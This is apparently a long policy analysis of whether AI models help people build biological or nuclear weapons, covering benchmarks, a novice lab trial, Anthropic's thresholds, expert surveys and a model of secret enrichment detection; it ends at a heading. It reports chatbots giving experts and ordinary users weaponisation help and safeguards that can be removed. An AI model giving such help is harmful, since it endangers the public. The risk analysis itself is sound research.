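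According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. This suggests that models have picked up some of what used to be tacit knowledge, but only the part that people can put into words. The question writers have already identified which details of a failed experiment matter, and the test doesn't require anyone to carry out the answer.

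Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested both novices using models and the models alone. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices were presumably asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

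A low score on these tests is fairly reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide someone well through laboratory work. A high score is much harder to interpret. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that developers could use such tests to help rule out danger as long as experts outscored the models. Models now beat experts on most of the tests, so the scores cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also left open how far good scores translate into help in a real laboratory.

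Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. Its first scripts contained errors, but it corrected them after seeing the error messages, and all three experiments then worked. The robot did the part that normally needs steady hands. This setup reduces the skill required, but only for one step and for someone who has the robot.

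In November OpenAI published a set of 100 tasks using raw laboratory data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what researchers see every day. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which checks models' plans for assembling DNA in a simulator, acknowledges that no simulator captures every difference in ingredients and handling. The test also gives the model only one chance to answer, whereas a scientist would report what went wrong and ask again.

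### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of people in a laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the models.

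The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. Their tasks represented steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

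This experiment is close to the bottleneck test because both groups had the same material, equipment and time, but only one could ask an AI model. The researchers had also collected experts' predictions beforehand, so the results show how well those experts understood the problem.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
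| Average forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, and both groups did much worse than expected. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

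Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with no effect or some harm, although the estimated probability of a benefit was about 86 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

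The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others. The AI group also finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. These results overlap, because anyone who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier stage, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

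The internet group reached 55 percent even though the researchers had expected novices to struggle with cell culture. The work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos can evidently teach some skills that are hard to describe in text, and they were already available to everyone.

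### What the null result shows

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

The trial is poor evidence against a moderate effect. So few people in the internet group finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling a small chance of success would matter much more if many people were trying to make a weapon than if hardly anyone was.

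Some conditions in the trial also made the work easier than it would be in a real plot, and others made it harder. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody had to buy supplies, hide from the police or put the separate steps together. But they could work only during sessions, could not ask anyone for help and had just four hours of training in using AI models. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A determined person might practise for a year, or a group might recruit a biologist, and the trial did not test either case.

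The trial's biggest limitation is now the age of its models. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the sixth week, and developers have since replaced every model used in the trial.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

Many people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way of joining them. A computer can make both choices from the sequences alone.

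The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. That rate makes clumsy laboratory work look like a bigger problem than it was, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

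About half of the 60 people who requested materials had a plan that could not succeed, and the models had often given them wrong advice. In terms of the bottleneck test, participants lacked explicit as well as tacit knowledge. But 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. The 41 percent success rate among people with workable plans may also overestimate how well the others would have done with one, since people who got a correct plan may have been more careful in the laboratory too.

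Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a future trial to find more uplift, which seems likely for this task. But correct answers in researchers' tests don't show that a model can help a novice finish an experiment.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet, but it was too small to produce statistically significant results.

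Time is a bigger obstacle to more trials than money. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the Active Site trial, it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for the set of tests that includes ProtocolQA. But the trial took four people more than a year, while companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. It also wants trials with experts, who are harder to recruit than students and whose success at original research is harder to define.

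The British government may now pay for some of this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Plans on paper

A cheaper kind of trial asks people to write a plan instead of carrying it out. In one, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, although OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in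 early 2024. That trial, with 50 biologists and 50 students, found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

These trials can include planning and acquisition, which the laboratory trial left out. But a grader has to guess whether a plan would work, and there is some reason to distrust such guesses, since Aum's sarin factory leaked despite its leaders' plans.

Red-teaming by experts has a similar weakness. Specialists know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may get much better help than a novice would. But it is a reasonable test of what a trained person could get from a model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the newspaper that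 introducing genetic material into cells does not by itself reliably produce a virus.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, is what limits the development of novel weapons.

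In 2026 the company treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model fell short of CB-2 because it made plans too complicated and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. In a trial of written plans, the graders judged that no plan both owed a great deal to the model and could credibly be carried out.

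Anthropic became less certain of its judgment on CB-2 as its models improved. In June it called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it again judged that its latest model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, but "with some uncertainty".

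The CB-1 finding is compatible with the laboratory trial, though the two seem to conflict. Anthropic was judging models about a year newer than those in the trial, and it is deliberately cautious, since a company can treat a threshold as reached because it can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic has not shown that novices with Mythos 5.1 can make a weapon. The finding should still carry some weight, because Anthropic responds to it by restricting biology questions that many paying customers have good reasons to ask.

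CB-2 is harder to assess from outside. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed the threshold's definition in the spring. The old definition covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, which sounds harder to meet. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, the company also considers whether a model would meaningfully speed experts up. The review notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

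In September Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a scientist was preparing a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. It banned the accounts but said it could not tell whether the scientists meant harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company regards the cases as evidence of what its models can do, not as evidence that anyone would use the work for a weapon.

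Anthropic also says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that this is no longer true of its newer models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. If so, the important change between 2025 and 2026 may have been in how much the models help experts, whom the main laboratory trial did not include.

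### Experts go to the newspapers

Two American newspapers published more alarming accounts in 2026. Biosecurity experts who test models for AI companies told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed help with turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot had suggested how to make a pathogen resist treatment and where to release it. According to SFist's summary of the article, he found it chilling that the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

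Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and did not enable real-world harm. They acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. Relman said one company had added safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient.

The companies' reply is weaker than it seems, because public information can be hard to find and put together, as the Nth Country Experiment showed, and someone who does not know what to ask gains a lot from being told. But the experts' accounts have no control group. Relman has spent his career studying microbes, so he could recognise a useful suggestion, and nobody checked what a novice would have made of the same conversation or found with a search engine. Experts quoted in the article also thought an attack would still take a lot of expertise.

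In July the Wall Street Journal reported on ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. Experts who reviewed them judged some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology to follow, according to Herald Business. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but had not told the police, and American law did not require it to. The company said its safeguards had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse such requests.

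These conversations are better evidence that the safeguards failed in ordinary use than a planned test would be. But a person who understands an answer may not be able to carry it out. Many novices in the laboratory trial could understand the models' answers, but those answers were often wrong.

### Why nuclear tests stay secret

Almost none of this evidence concerns nuclear weapons. One Anthropic system card from early 2026 covers nuclear and radiological risks in part of a page and biological risks in about ten.

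The main reason is that marking a model's answer requires knowing the right one. In biology, the marker can usually look it up in a journal. For nuclear weapons, the important answers are often classified, and under the rule in the *Progressive* case, even an outsider's own conclusions about weapon design can be secret. A company that wrote a serious set of questions and answers could therefore create secrets. Government scientists could mark the answers, but publishing the marks would show everyone which of the model's guesses were right. The managers of the Nth Country Experiment similarly worried that a raised eyebrow could show the participants whether they were right.

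Anthropic has had help with such tests from the National Nuclear Security Administration, its partner on the nuclear classifier, but outsiders see very little of the results. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, with its 153 students, is also not possible because no one would give the participants plutonium. The claim that AI adds little to nuclear risk may well be right for small groups, but no one has publicly tested it in a way that could prove it wrong.

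Outsiders can test the chatbots, as the historian Alex Wellerstein did informally in 2025. He knows the declassified record unusually well, so he is well placed to notice when a chatbot gets public information wrong. But someone working from open sources can't confirm a plausible answer about something still secret. An informal test also has no control group, and the chatbots of 2025 are a poor guide to current ones.

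### A survey of weapons experts

Few measurements exist, so the other available evidence is expert opinion. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, draws on a year of interviews and surveys of specialists. The Vienna centre that published Lackner and Kara's study also published this one. The respondents worked in government, universities and industry, mostly in the United States and allied countries. They could skip questions outside their field, so most core questions had 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

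For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka sum up AI's effect as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". Most respondents thought that specialised AI tools with good data could help with design and simulation, but they expected less from general models such as ChatGPT. AI might also help engineers optimise an enrichment plant or find faults in it, but Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI cannot produce fissile material or replace hands-on experience.

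The slogan fits a terrorist group better than a state. According to the study, AI is likely to be more useful to countries developing their first nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which finished optimising their designs long ago. A new programme that runs its centrifuges more efficiently gets its material sooner, so for a government, efficiency and access are not entirely separate.

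For biological weapons, most respondents agreed that AI could help design or alter pathogens, again if it had good data, and many saw automation as a major help to well-resourced programmes. They also stressed that biology is "messy" and that a design on a computer may not work in a living organism. For chemical weapons, they strongly agreed that AI could predict toxicity and help design new agents, but they thought the claim that it could automate most of the production was exaggerated.

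Across all three, the respondents called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps people who are already capable more than novices. For chemical and biological weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to most help people in the middle, such as scientists who know the basic science but have never worked on a weapon. Nearly all respondents also said AI could make an attack worse by spreading false information about it.

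The laboratory trial's results fit the survey's doubts about novices better than they fit the forecasters' predictions. But many of the interviewed experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice, and that now looks too strong. The trial's novices started out needing answers to very basic questions, and more than half of them learned to grow human cells, though this is only an early step.

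The study's central premise is also dated. Bajema and Zarka argue that AI is only as good as its training data, and that today's tools can directly affect only those parts of weapons-making that have been turned into digital data. They expect this to limit what AI can do, because good data on weapons is mostly secret or does not exist. That is still a sensible reason to doubt that a public model can explain how to build a modern warhead.

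But models can now go beyond patterns from their training by searching for documents, running calculations and using the results to correct their mistakes. In *ABC-Bench*, the model could use error messages to fix its script for the laboratory robot, so it did not need to have seen a perfect one before. Feedback like this can make up for missing data when a computer can check the work quickly. It helps much less when the only way to find out whether something works is to build it, as with most of the difficult engineering in a nuclear weapon. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly, and named robotics as one thing that might change it.

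## AI, access to materials and the detection of secret programmes

An AI model cannot produce plutonium, but it might help somebody steal some or build a plant to make it. AI would then make material easier to obtain, so people who think material is the bottleneck would have to worry about AI as they do about physical security at nuclear sites.

A terrorist group would mainly want AI's help with stealing material, while a government would want help with producing it in secret. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have AI too, so the outcome also depends on whether it helps them find secret programmes more than it helps governments hide them.

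### Guarded sites

In 2025, the Vienna centre and the Frontier Model Forum ran workshops on theft and sabotage, where the experts mostly expected AI to speed up threats that nuclear sites already prepare for. Lackner and Kara think AI is more likely to "enhance and accelerate" an attacker's existing abilities than to create new kinds of attack, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it a possible accelerant. Anyone who wanted Category I material, the grade that needs the strongest protection, would probably still need physical access to it.

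That is the main reason the experts are relatively calm. Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The Forum thinks that these barriers and the long experience behind them substantially reduce the risk from AI, and that biology has no equivalent.

Some of the experts also doubted how much of AI's help is new, since older software could already sort through large amounts of data. But the nuclear industry publishes a lot about its plants so that the public can check that they are safe, and AI makes it much easier to read all of it. Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may need to reconsider how much they release. Releasing less would make it harder for outsiders to notice when a plant is badly run.

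Lackner and Kara expect the nuclear sector, rather than AI companies, to do most of the work of reducing the risk. AI companies do not know each plant's weak points, and governments have good reasons not to tell them. Some developers also release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Physical protection, such as guards and vaults, does not depend on which model a thief has used.

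These are the impressions of invited experts, and nobody has tested them publicly. Known thefts give them some support. The engineer who stole uranium from the Luch institute already worked there, so a chatbot's advice would probably have added little. But a more ambitious group might want more help than he did, and the experts' lack of alarm depends on sites being as well guarded as they should be, which Pelindaba was not in 2007.

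AI might also help protect civilian nuclear material. Stephen Herzog has proposed a six-month American and Chinese trial to test this, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*.

### Secret enrichment and printed parts

A government that makes its own material doesn't have to get past guards, but it has to build a plant without other governments noticing. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for NTI. Several worried that AI and advanced manufacturing together could give more countries access to weapon-usable material, especially through secret uranium enrichment.

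Part of the concern is that a weapons plant can be much smaller than a commercial one, because fuelling a large power station for one year takes many times the enrichment work needed for a single weapon. The interviewees thought AI could make such a plant easier to build and hide by passing on know-how that only a few engineers now have, warning researchers about dead ends, or helping them discover new methods.

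If more countries could enrich uranium, investigators would also find it harder to trace the material after a nuclear explosion. A government would then have less reason to fear retaliation for giving a bomb to terrorists.

Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions, and the same interviewees stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme. Kemp's history of centrifuges also makes the effect of AI on enrichment harder to judge. If nearly all states could already build a basic centrifuge without help, AI cannot give many more countries that ability. It could still save a capable country time, or help it build a smaller plant that is harder to find.

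The most specific version of the worry involves 3D printing, which builds objects from digital files. Customs officers can stop a crate of centrifuge parts much more easily than an emailed file. Allison and Herzog suggest that a government could use AI to help design an enrichment plant and then print some of the parts that suppliers refuse to sell. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* likewise warns that AI and 3D printing together could help countries evade controls.

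3D printing has prompted alarming predictions, such as a 2015 Washington Post headline claiming that people would soon be printing nuclear weapons at home. An early workshop brief from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, judged the proliferation risk to be low, but noted that there was little data on whether any country used 3D printing in its nuclear production.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives several reasons to think the risk is still low. 3D printers are slow and have trouble with large parts. Much of the work before and after printing is still manual, and engineers know less about how printed parts will behave than they do about conventional ones. Suppliers already control some of the metal powders, so an order for them could alert intelligence agencies, as North Korea's orders for aluminium tubes did.

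A plant full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Heat probably helped outsiders find North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Printing could make a government's equipment purchases harder to notice, but it would do little to hide the plant once it was running.

The evidence for some of these points is getting old. The German parliament's technology office described the practical limits of 3D printing in 2017, and the study Montgomery cites to show there is no sign of added risk is from the same year. Printers have improved since then. The point about heat depends on physics, so it should hold for longer.

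### Can countries absorb the technology?

Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and better satellites to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He began developing the argument in *Double or Nothing* (2020), and it rests on four stages through which a technology spreads:

- *diffusion*, when new users get hold of it;
- *adoption*, when they put it into regular use;
- *integration*, when they change their existing systems to include it;
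- *stabilisation*, when other governments respond and try to limit the effect.

Warnings about a new technology usually concern the first stage, but a country can fail at any later stage. Its success depends largely on what Montgomery calls *absorption capacity*, which includes money, equipment, mature institutions and the ability to focus and experiment. Governments that ask for foreign help are often the least able to use it.

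His test case is A. Q. Khan's network, which he argues slowed its buyers down even though it sold them working technology. Khan's stolen drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and they showed a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also did not explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or dimensions.

Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's. Kemp estimates that the more complicated machine took six years to develop, while countries that built simple ones for themselves took two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties. The buyers all used similar parts, so Western intelligence agencies knew what to look for and often learned about one country's plans from another's.

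Montgomery is too generous in calling the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. Pakistan got its bomb, and nobody knows whether its engineers could have built the simpler machine in two years. North Korea chose a better design than Iran or Libya, and although it used plutonium in its first test, enrichment has since helped it build a larger arsenal. Kroenig's statistics on sensitive assistance are also evidence against Montgomery's view.

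The bigger question is whether AI could help a weapons programme more than centrifuge drawings did. Khan's customers could not learn from a drawing why a part was a certain size, but engineers can ask an AI model and may get the right answer. AI could therefore increase a country's absorption capacity, which Montgomery treats as a limit on what any new technology can do. In his essay, he discusses AI mostly as a tool for detection and says little about this possibility.

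Allison and Herzog similarly object that companies make general-purpose models good at mathematics, coding and science because customers will pay for those skills, some of which are also useful in a weapons programme. They argue that most countries will therefore already have people who know how to use AI, just as Ukraine had hobby drone racers who became the core of its military drone operations.

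The drone comparison is weaker than it looks, because hobby drones are cheap and a pilot finds out within seconds whether a change has worked. Engineers who make a mistake with a centrifuge may lose the machine and weeks of work, as the Iranians did. AI also cannot easily fix the kind of bad management that Hymans blames for Iraq's failure. It might reduce the number of specialists a programme needs, which would help a little, but somebody still has to organise them and tell the leader when the project is failing.

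Montgomery is probably right that a country with weak institutions will get less from AI than people have warned. His argument is less reassuring about a country with good engineers and factories that has never decided to build a bomb.

### AI for the people looking

Analysts have much more satellite data than they used to. Commercial satellites now take detailed pictures of most places every day, and some carry sensors that detect heat. In remarks published by New Paradigms Forum as *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, a former State Department official says that commercial pictures and data analysis have greatly strengthened monitoring that doesn't rely on secret sources.

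Shaw and colleagues describe how a team led by Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, searched for a factory whose interior appeared in the background of a propaganda film that North Korea released in 2013. The team noticed the odd placing of the windows and built a model of the factory with free software. It used defectors' accounts to narrow the search, then looked through satellite images until it found two buildings that matched. The factory assembled missile launchers rather than producing nuclear material, but the same kind of search can help find other secret sites.

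People did all of that work. AI could do some of the tedious part, such as comparing thousands of images and marking any changes. But Allison and Herzog say fully automatic detection is still difficult because governments disguise nuclear sites. Montgomery adds that governments also learn from published satellite pictures what outsiders can see. A country that sees analysts find one plant will hide the next one better.

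Trade records are another source. In 2019 and 2020 NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched public data for suspicious nuclear trade. Machine learning saved hundreds of hours of work and found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier searches by hand. In one set of more than 4 million records, it helped find 50 new leads.

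A lead is only a reason to look more closely, and secret programmes are so rare that even a good tool will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 4 million shipments belong to a secret programme, and that a tool catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would find 18 of the 20, but investigators would have to pick them out from about 4,000 innocent shipments that it also flagged. They can do better by combining trade data with satellite pictures or intelligence, as one of NTI's interviewees recommended.

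Trials have had mixed results. In one that Montgomery describes, researchers at the Savannah River laboratory in the United States used machine learning to search news articles for signs of nuclear proliferation, but it missed some risks they already knew about. He also worries that AI systems often cannot show how they reached a conclusion. This matters more to inspectors than to most users, because a government accused of cheating will demand the evidence. Such a government could also use AI to fake pictures or documents as cover.

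The IAEA is trying out AI in its own work. Software can pick out unusual moments in recordings from inspection cameras, and engineers are developing *digital twins*, computer models of a plant that show how it should behave if nobody is diverting material. Diplomats have paid less attention to such uses. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* argues that debate among the treaty's members concentrates on AI in the command of nuclear weapons and neglects technology already used in the civilian nuclear industry.

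New tools also reach inspectors slowly. Allison and Herzog point out that promising software can sit unused for years while governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets, or while the agency checks that it works. Large improvements have usually followed a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

AI is also little help where inspectors have no access, as in Iran. If a government has taken down the cameras, there are no new recordings for software to analyse.

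### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a mathematical model. They give a score to proliferators' ability to build and hide a programme, which starts at 20, and another to the world's ability to detect one, which starts at 50. What matters is the gap between them:

gap = proliferators' score − detection score

The gap begins at −30, which means that detection is far ahead. The model converts it into a chance of detection:

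chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

An earlier equation in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators pulled ahead. The version above fits the article's explanation and comes close to its main results.

| Gap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 (the start) | almost 100% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +20 or more | 10% |

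The chance of detection never falls below 10 percent because Allison and Herzog assume that some sign of a programme can always leak out. Most of the change in that chance happens when the gap between proliferators and detectors is within a few points of zero, so the result depends mainly on when proliferators overtake detectors.

Detection improves in two steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. The proliferators' score follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at 120:

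proliferators' score after *t* years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *g* is the growth rate. The slowest of the three cases uses the pace at which 3D printing and commercial satellite images have spread. The middle case uses the pace of improvement in computer chips, and the fastest assumes that capabilities double every seven months, as Allison and Herzog say some AI capabilities do.

The model's last assumption is that governments start an average of one secret weapons programme every twenty years (0.05 a year). Adding up the attempts that escape detection over ten years gives the following results.

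| AI growth | Doubling time | Proliferators move ahead after | Expected undetected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Middle | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
| Fast | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |

In the fast case, proliferators are ahead for about 8.9 of the ten years, governments start 0.05 programmes a year, and 90 percent of those escape detection. This gives 8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.40 undetected programmes.

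Governments might also start more programmes if they thought they could avoid detection. Allison and Herzog therefore let the rate of attempts rise to as much as four times the normal rate once proliferators are far ahead. This makes no difference in the slow case. In the fast case they report 1.44 expected undetected attempts, or a 76 percent chance of at least one, although the values they print give about 1.34 expected attempts.

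They then add a crash programme of better detection. This removes nearly all of the risk in the slow case and halves it in the middle case. It hardly helps in the fast case, because the detection score reaches only 82 while the proliferators' score approaches 120. They conclude that if AI improves that quickly, governments would get more from restricting the technology itself, or from giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

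Allison and Herzog say that the model is meant to organise the argument, not to predict the future. They chose many of the values because they seemed plausible. The rate of 0.05 comes from assuming that each of about ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in a given year. They compare this rate with the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any that nobody found.

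The seven-month doubling time is harder to defend. It describes how fast AI systems are improving at certain tasks, but the model applies the same rate to a government's ability to build and hide a nuclear programme. That ability will improve much more slowly if Montgomery is even partly right about absorption.

An attempt to build a bomb can also go undetected and still fail. Iraq kept much of its programme hidden through the 1980s but had no weapon in 1991.

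### The ceiling decides the answer

The model represents limits on fissile material only through its ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog accept that even extremely capable AI could not remove the physical limits on producing material. But without the crash programme, detection never rises above 59, so the ceiling lets proliferators pass that level easily, however scarce material is.

They tested other ceilings, from 100 to 140, and found that the choice mattered much less than some of their other assumptions. All these values are far above the detection score. The table below also shows the fast case with lower ceilings. It keeps everything else the same and leaves out the extra attempts governments might make when they are ahead.

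| Ceiling on the proliferators' score | Expected undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 |
| 55 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 120 (the published value) | 0.40 |
| 140 | 0.40 |

With a ceiling of 50, the risk falls by more than 90 percent. AI improves just as quickly, but the proliferators' score levels off just below 50 and never overtakes detection. Letting governments exploit a gap changes almost nothing, because no gap opens in their favour. The crash programme would remove very little risk, and the case for restricting AI to prevent secret nuclear programmes would mostly disappear.

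The model therefore cannot show whether material will go on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the answer depends on a ceiling chosen in advance. The scores have no units, so nobody can measure whether the ceiling should be 50 or 120. A low ceiling makes more sense for a terrorist group that cannot enrich uranium at all than for a government, since Pakistan and North Korea both produced material despite the controls.

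Combining everything into one score also hides the disagreement about materials. In the model, better design work can make up for a shortage of material, which the bottleneck formula rules out. Separate scores would be more useful, especially since Allison and Herzog themselves point out that designing a weapon is much easier to hide than producing its material. An AI model that helped only with design would do little for a country with no uranium plant. One that helped engineers build a smaller, less visible plant would matter far more, but no public test measures whether any AI model can do that.

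## Judging a model's effect on risk and choosing safeguards

Allison and Herzog's model combines skill and material into a single score. Separating them takes only simple arithmetic and shows how two people can agree that fissile material is the main obstacle to a bomb but disagree about whether AI makes a bomb more likely.

### Two ways to combine the inputs

Under the bottleneck formula, the result for a group with no fissile material stays at zero, however much a model teaches it.

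Risk analysts more often multiply. They estimate the chance that a group gets enough material, and the chance that it knows enough to use it:

chance of success = chance of enough material × chance of knowing enough

Here "knowing enough" covers both tacit and explicit knowledge, and the formula leaves out equipment and organisation for simplicity. Doubling either chance doubles the result, however small the other is. Mueller multiplied the chances of overcoming his twenty barriers in the same way.

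Both formulas can be true. If 1,000 groups want a bomb and one of them gets enough fissile material, the bottleneck formula holds for the other 999, because a better chatbot can't make up for the missing material. Whether the remaining group can build a bomb depends on whether it knows enough. Nobody can tell in advance which group will get the material, so anyone estimating the total risk has to multiply the chance that a group gets it by the chance that such a group knows enough to use it. AI could therefore double the chance of an attack even though nearly every would-be nuclear terrorist lacks material.

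AI's effect on the risk depends on who gets the material. A group that can steal highly enriched uranium from a guarded site may have already recruited physicists, in which case AI would add little to what it knows. But the uranium could also go to somebody like the engineer at Luch, who took it home without having a buyer. Suppose that one group in 1,000 gets the material, and that AI raises the share of all groups that know enough to build a weapon from 20 to 40 percent.

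| Who gets the material | Risk without AI | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only groups that know enough already | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Groups with average knowledge | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Only groups that need AI to know enough | 0 | 0.001 |

The top row gives the same answer as the bottleneck formula. People who say that AI adds nothing to nuclear risk are therefore assuming that anyone able to get plutonium will already have people who can use it. That is plausible for a rich group that plans the whole plot carefully, but less so for a group that gets plutonium by luck. It was not true of Libya, which bought a weapon design that nobody in the country could evaluate.

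### An example with invented numbers

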